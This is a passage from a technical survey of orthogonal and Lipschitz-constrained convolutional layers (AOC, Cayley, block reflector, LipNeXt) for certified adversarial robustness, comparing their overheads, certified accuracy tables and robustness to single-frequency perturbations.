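AOC adds between 70 and 102 milliseconds per step. It builds each kernel once per step regardless of batch size, so the relative overhead falls from 75 per cent with 128 images to 13 per cent with 512. At the largest batch size, the older code adds about eight times as much time as AOC. Much of the improvement comes from combining the small pieces in parallel instead of one after another.

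*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with AOC and several other constrained layers. It states an overhead of at most 13 per cent at a batch size of 256, but the timings above give 25 per cent at that size.

The library also deals with batch normalisation and skip connections, which can undo a cap. It replaces batch normalisation with a step that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For skip connections, one option is a weighted average of a block's input and output, which keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 if the block's own constant is 1.

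Its tests uncovered an error in published code. An activation function meant to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its constant was √2. Ten such activations in a row would raise the network's Lipschitz bound 32-fold, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 could be 32 times too large.

### Constructions in the frequency domain

Another approach makes the frequency response matrices orthogonal directly. Trockman and Kolter did this in 2021 with the Cayley transform. Their method subtracts a matrix's conjugate transpose from the matrix to get S, then computes (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, whose singular values all equal 1. For a one-by-one matrix, S is ia for some real a, and (1 − ia)/(1 + ia) has magnitude 1 because the numerator and denominator are conjugates.

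For a convolution, the program applies this formula to P(u, v) at each of the n² frequencies. Each inversion takes time proportional to c³, so the total grows as n²c³, as it does for the SVDs in the exact method. The resulting kernel is usually as large as the map. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer therefore works in the frequency domain even after training, applying a Fourier transform to its input and an inverse transform to its output. In the ResNet-34 test with 128 images per batch, Cayley layers took 4.3 times as long to train as ordinary convolutions, used four times as much memory and took nearly five times as long to run once trained.

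Block reflector layers, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the formula I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ at each frequency, where θ is the matrix of free parameters. Because θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ is a projector, the layer reverses the sign of one part of the signal and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, which preserves length. These layers also need Fourier transforms, and Hu and colleagues note that the complex arithmetic prevents the layers from fully using the fast low-precision modes of current GPUs.

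Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, use the frequency response itself as the layer's weights. With one channel, the spectral norm is the largest magnitude in the response, and only about half of the response's values need storing because of conjugate symmetry. With c channels, the program still has to compute the norm of a c × c matrix at each frequency. The design does not cap the norm. With one channel, a cap would be easy to add by scaling down any stored value whose magnitude exceeds it. This would be exact clipping as long as the kernel could be as large as the feature map.

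Margaryan and Hamelryck replaced the square matrices in a small vision transformer with such layers, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.5 to 71.6 per cent with a third fewer weights. We can infer little from this about robustness to single-frequency perturbations, because the layers act along the features of each patch and not across the image. Knowing the layers' norms also doesn't give a bound for the whole transformer, since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

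### LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices and pixel shifts instead of convolution kernels. Each block multiplies the channel values at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel up, down, left or right, and multiplies by the transpose of R. It then multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix and applies an activation function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

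With circular padding, LipNeXt's shifting step is mathematically a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel that has zeros in the corners, although Hu and colleagues call the network convolution-free. The basic piece of AOC splits the channel values into two perpendicular parts and shifts one of them, while LipNeXt splits them into five and shifts four. The singular values of the LipNeXt step's response to every wave therefore also all equal 1.

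This is practical because training only has to keep c × c matrices orthogonal. At each step, the optimiser multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of a small matrix A that equals minus its transpose. This exponential is orthogonal. For the smallest steps, the optimiser approximates the exponential with I + A + A²/2, and once per epoch it uses an SVD to reset all the singular values of the updated matrix to 1. According to Hu and colleagues, the extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

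Shifting with zero padding discards values at the edges, so it doesn't preserve the input's norm, but at first it worked better than circular padding. Hu and colleagues suspected that the network was using the zeros to locate the edges. When they gave the network explicit position information, circular padding worked better.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. The table gives it for the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The AOC figures come from Boissin and colleagues and the rest from Hu and colleagues. BRONet is a network of block reflector layers, and "generated images" means extra training images from an image-generating model.

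| Dataset | Network | Weights (millions) | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOC | 41 | No | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOC | 46 | Yes | 85.3 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
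| ImageNet | AOC | 53 | No | 42.1 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | about 2,000 | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

LipNeXt has the highest figures on both datasets, but it is also by far the largest network. Hu and colleagues describe its lead over earlier work on ImageNet as 3 points. That is its lead over BRONet trained without generated images. When trained with them, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt using about a twentieth of the weights.

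Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points, and the choice of layer seems to have a smaller effect. Hu and colleagues list results for seven ways of constraining the layers of CIFAR-10 networks with 59 to 83 million weights, all trained with generated images. Certified accuracy ranged from 76.4 per cent to 78.3 per cent. Block reflectors scored highest, but a penalty based on power iteration reached 78.1 per cent.

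The ranking of the designs also depends on the radius. At a radius of 108/255 and without generated images, an older design called AOL certified 49.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 45.9 per cent for the better of two LipNeXt models, although AOL's clean accuracy was only 71.6 per cent. Brau and colleagues do not rank the designs, because the best choice depends on the radius, the memory and the computing budget.

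On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, an epoch on ImageNet took 10.5 minutes for BRONet, 8.9 for a LipNeXt with one billion weights and 17.8 for one with two billion. The billion-weight model certified 40.3 per cent of images, beating BRONet without generated images. Part of its speed comes from low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on rounding errors throughout the program. They also describe a flawed certification program for another method. It certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

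A norm of 1 in every layer doesn't produce useful certificates by itself. Boissin and colleagues trained a second AOC network on CIFAR-10, with loss settings that favoured accuracy. It classified 91.5 per cent of clean images correctly without batch normalisation, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was zero because its margins were too small, even though its layers were as tightly constrained as those of the robust version.

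### Robustness to single waves

All these orthogonal networks meet a layer cap of 1 by construction, but their certificates cover only very faint waves. The radius of 36/255 is about an eleventh of the length of Tsuzuku and Sato's wave on CIFAR images, which had a peak of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, that radius allows a peak of only 0.13, and rounding the pixels to whole numbers would remove such a wave.

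Larger certified radii give more protection, but still not enough. The biggest LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, which covers waves with a peak of 2.8. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1, which corresponds to a peak of 0.9. It certified 22.4 per cent of images and had a clean accuracy of 41.0 per cent.

The structure of the layers gives some reason to expect resistance even beyond the certified radius. A stride-1 orthogonal convolution with equal numbers of input and output channels neither amplifies nor weakens a wave of any frequency. However, LipNeXt ends by taking the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions. Averaging would cancel a wave that reached this point unaltered, but the ℓ2 norm doesn't, so the wave can still affect the label. The activation functions and the final layer may also make the network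 more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and the linear theory cannot predict which.

Only a direct test could show whether these designs defend against single-frequency perturbations, but the main experiments on them measure certificates or use standard attacks. *LipSSD* comes closest to testing perturbations beyond what a certificate covers. Lébé and colleagues constrained most of an object detector and attacked it with several white-box methods, without computing certificates. Combining the constraint with adversarial training gave up to 15 points higher detection accuracy under attacks not used in training than adversarial training alone.

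Most of that detector's convolutions are not exactly orthogonal. Lébé and colleagues reshape the kernel into a matrix, orthogonalise it, then scale it down to allow for overlapping patches. With a 3 × 3 kernel, the resulting layer can shrink the norm of some waves to a third while leaving others unchanged, so it can still favour some frequencies.
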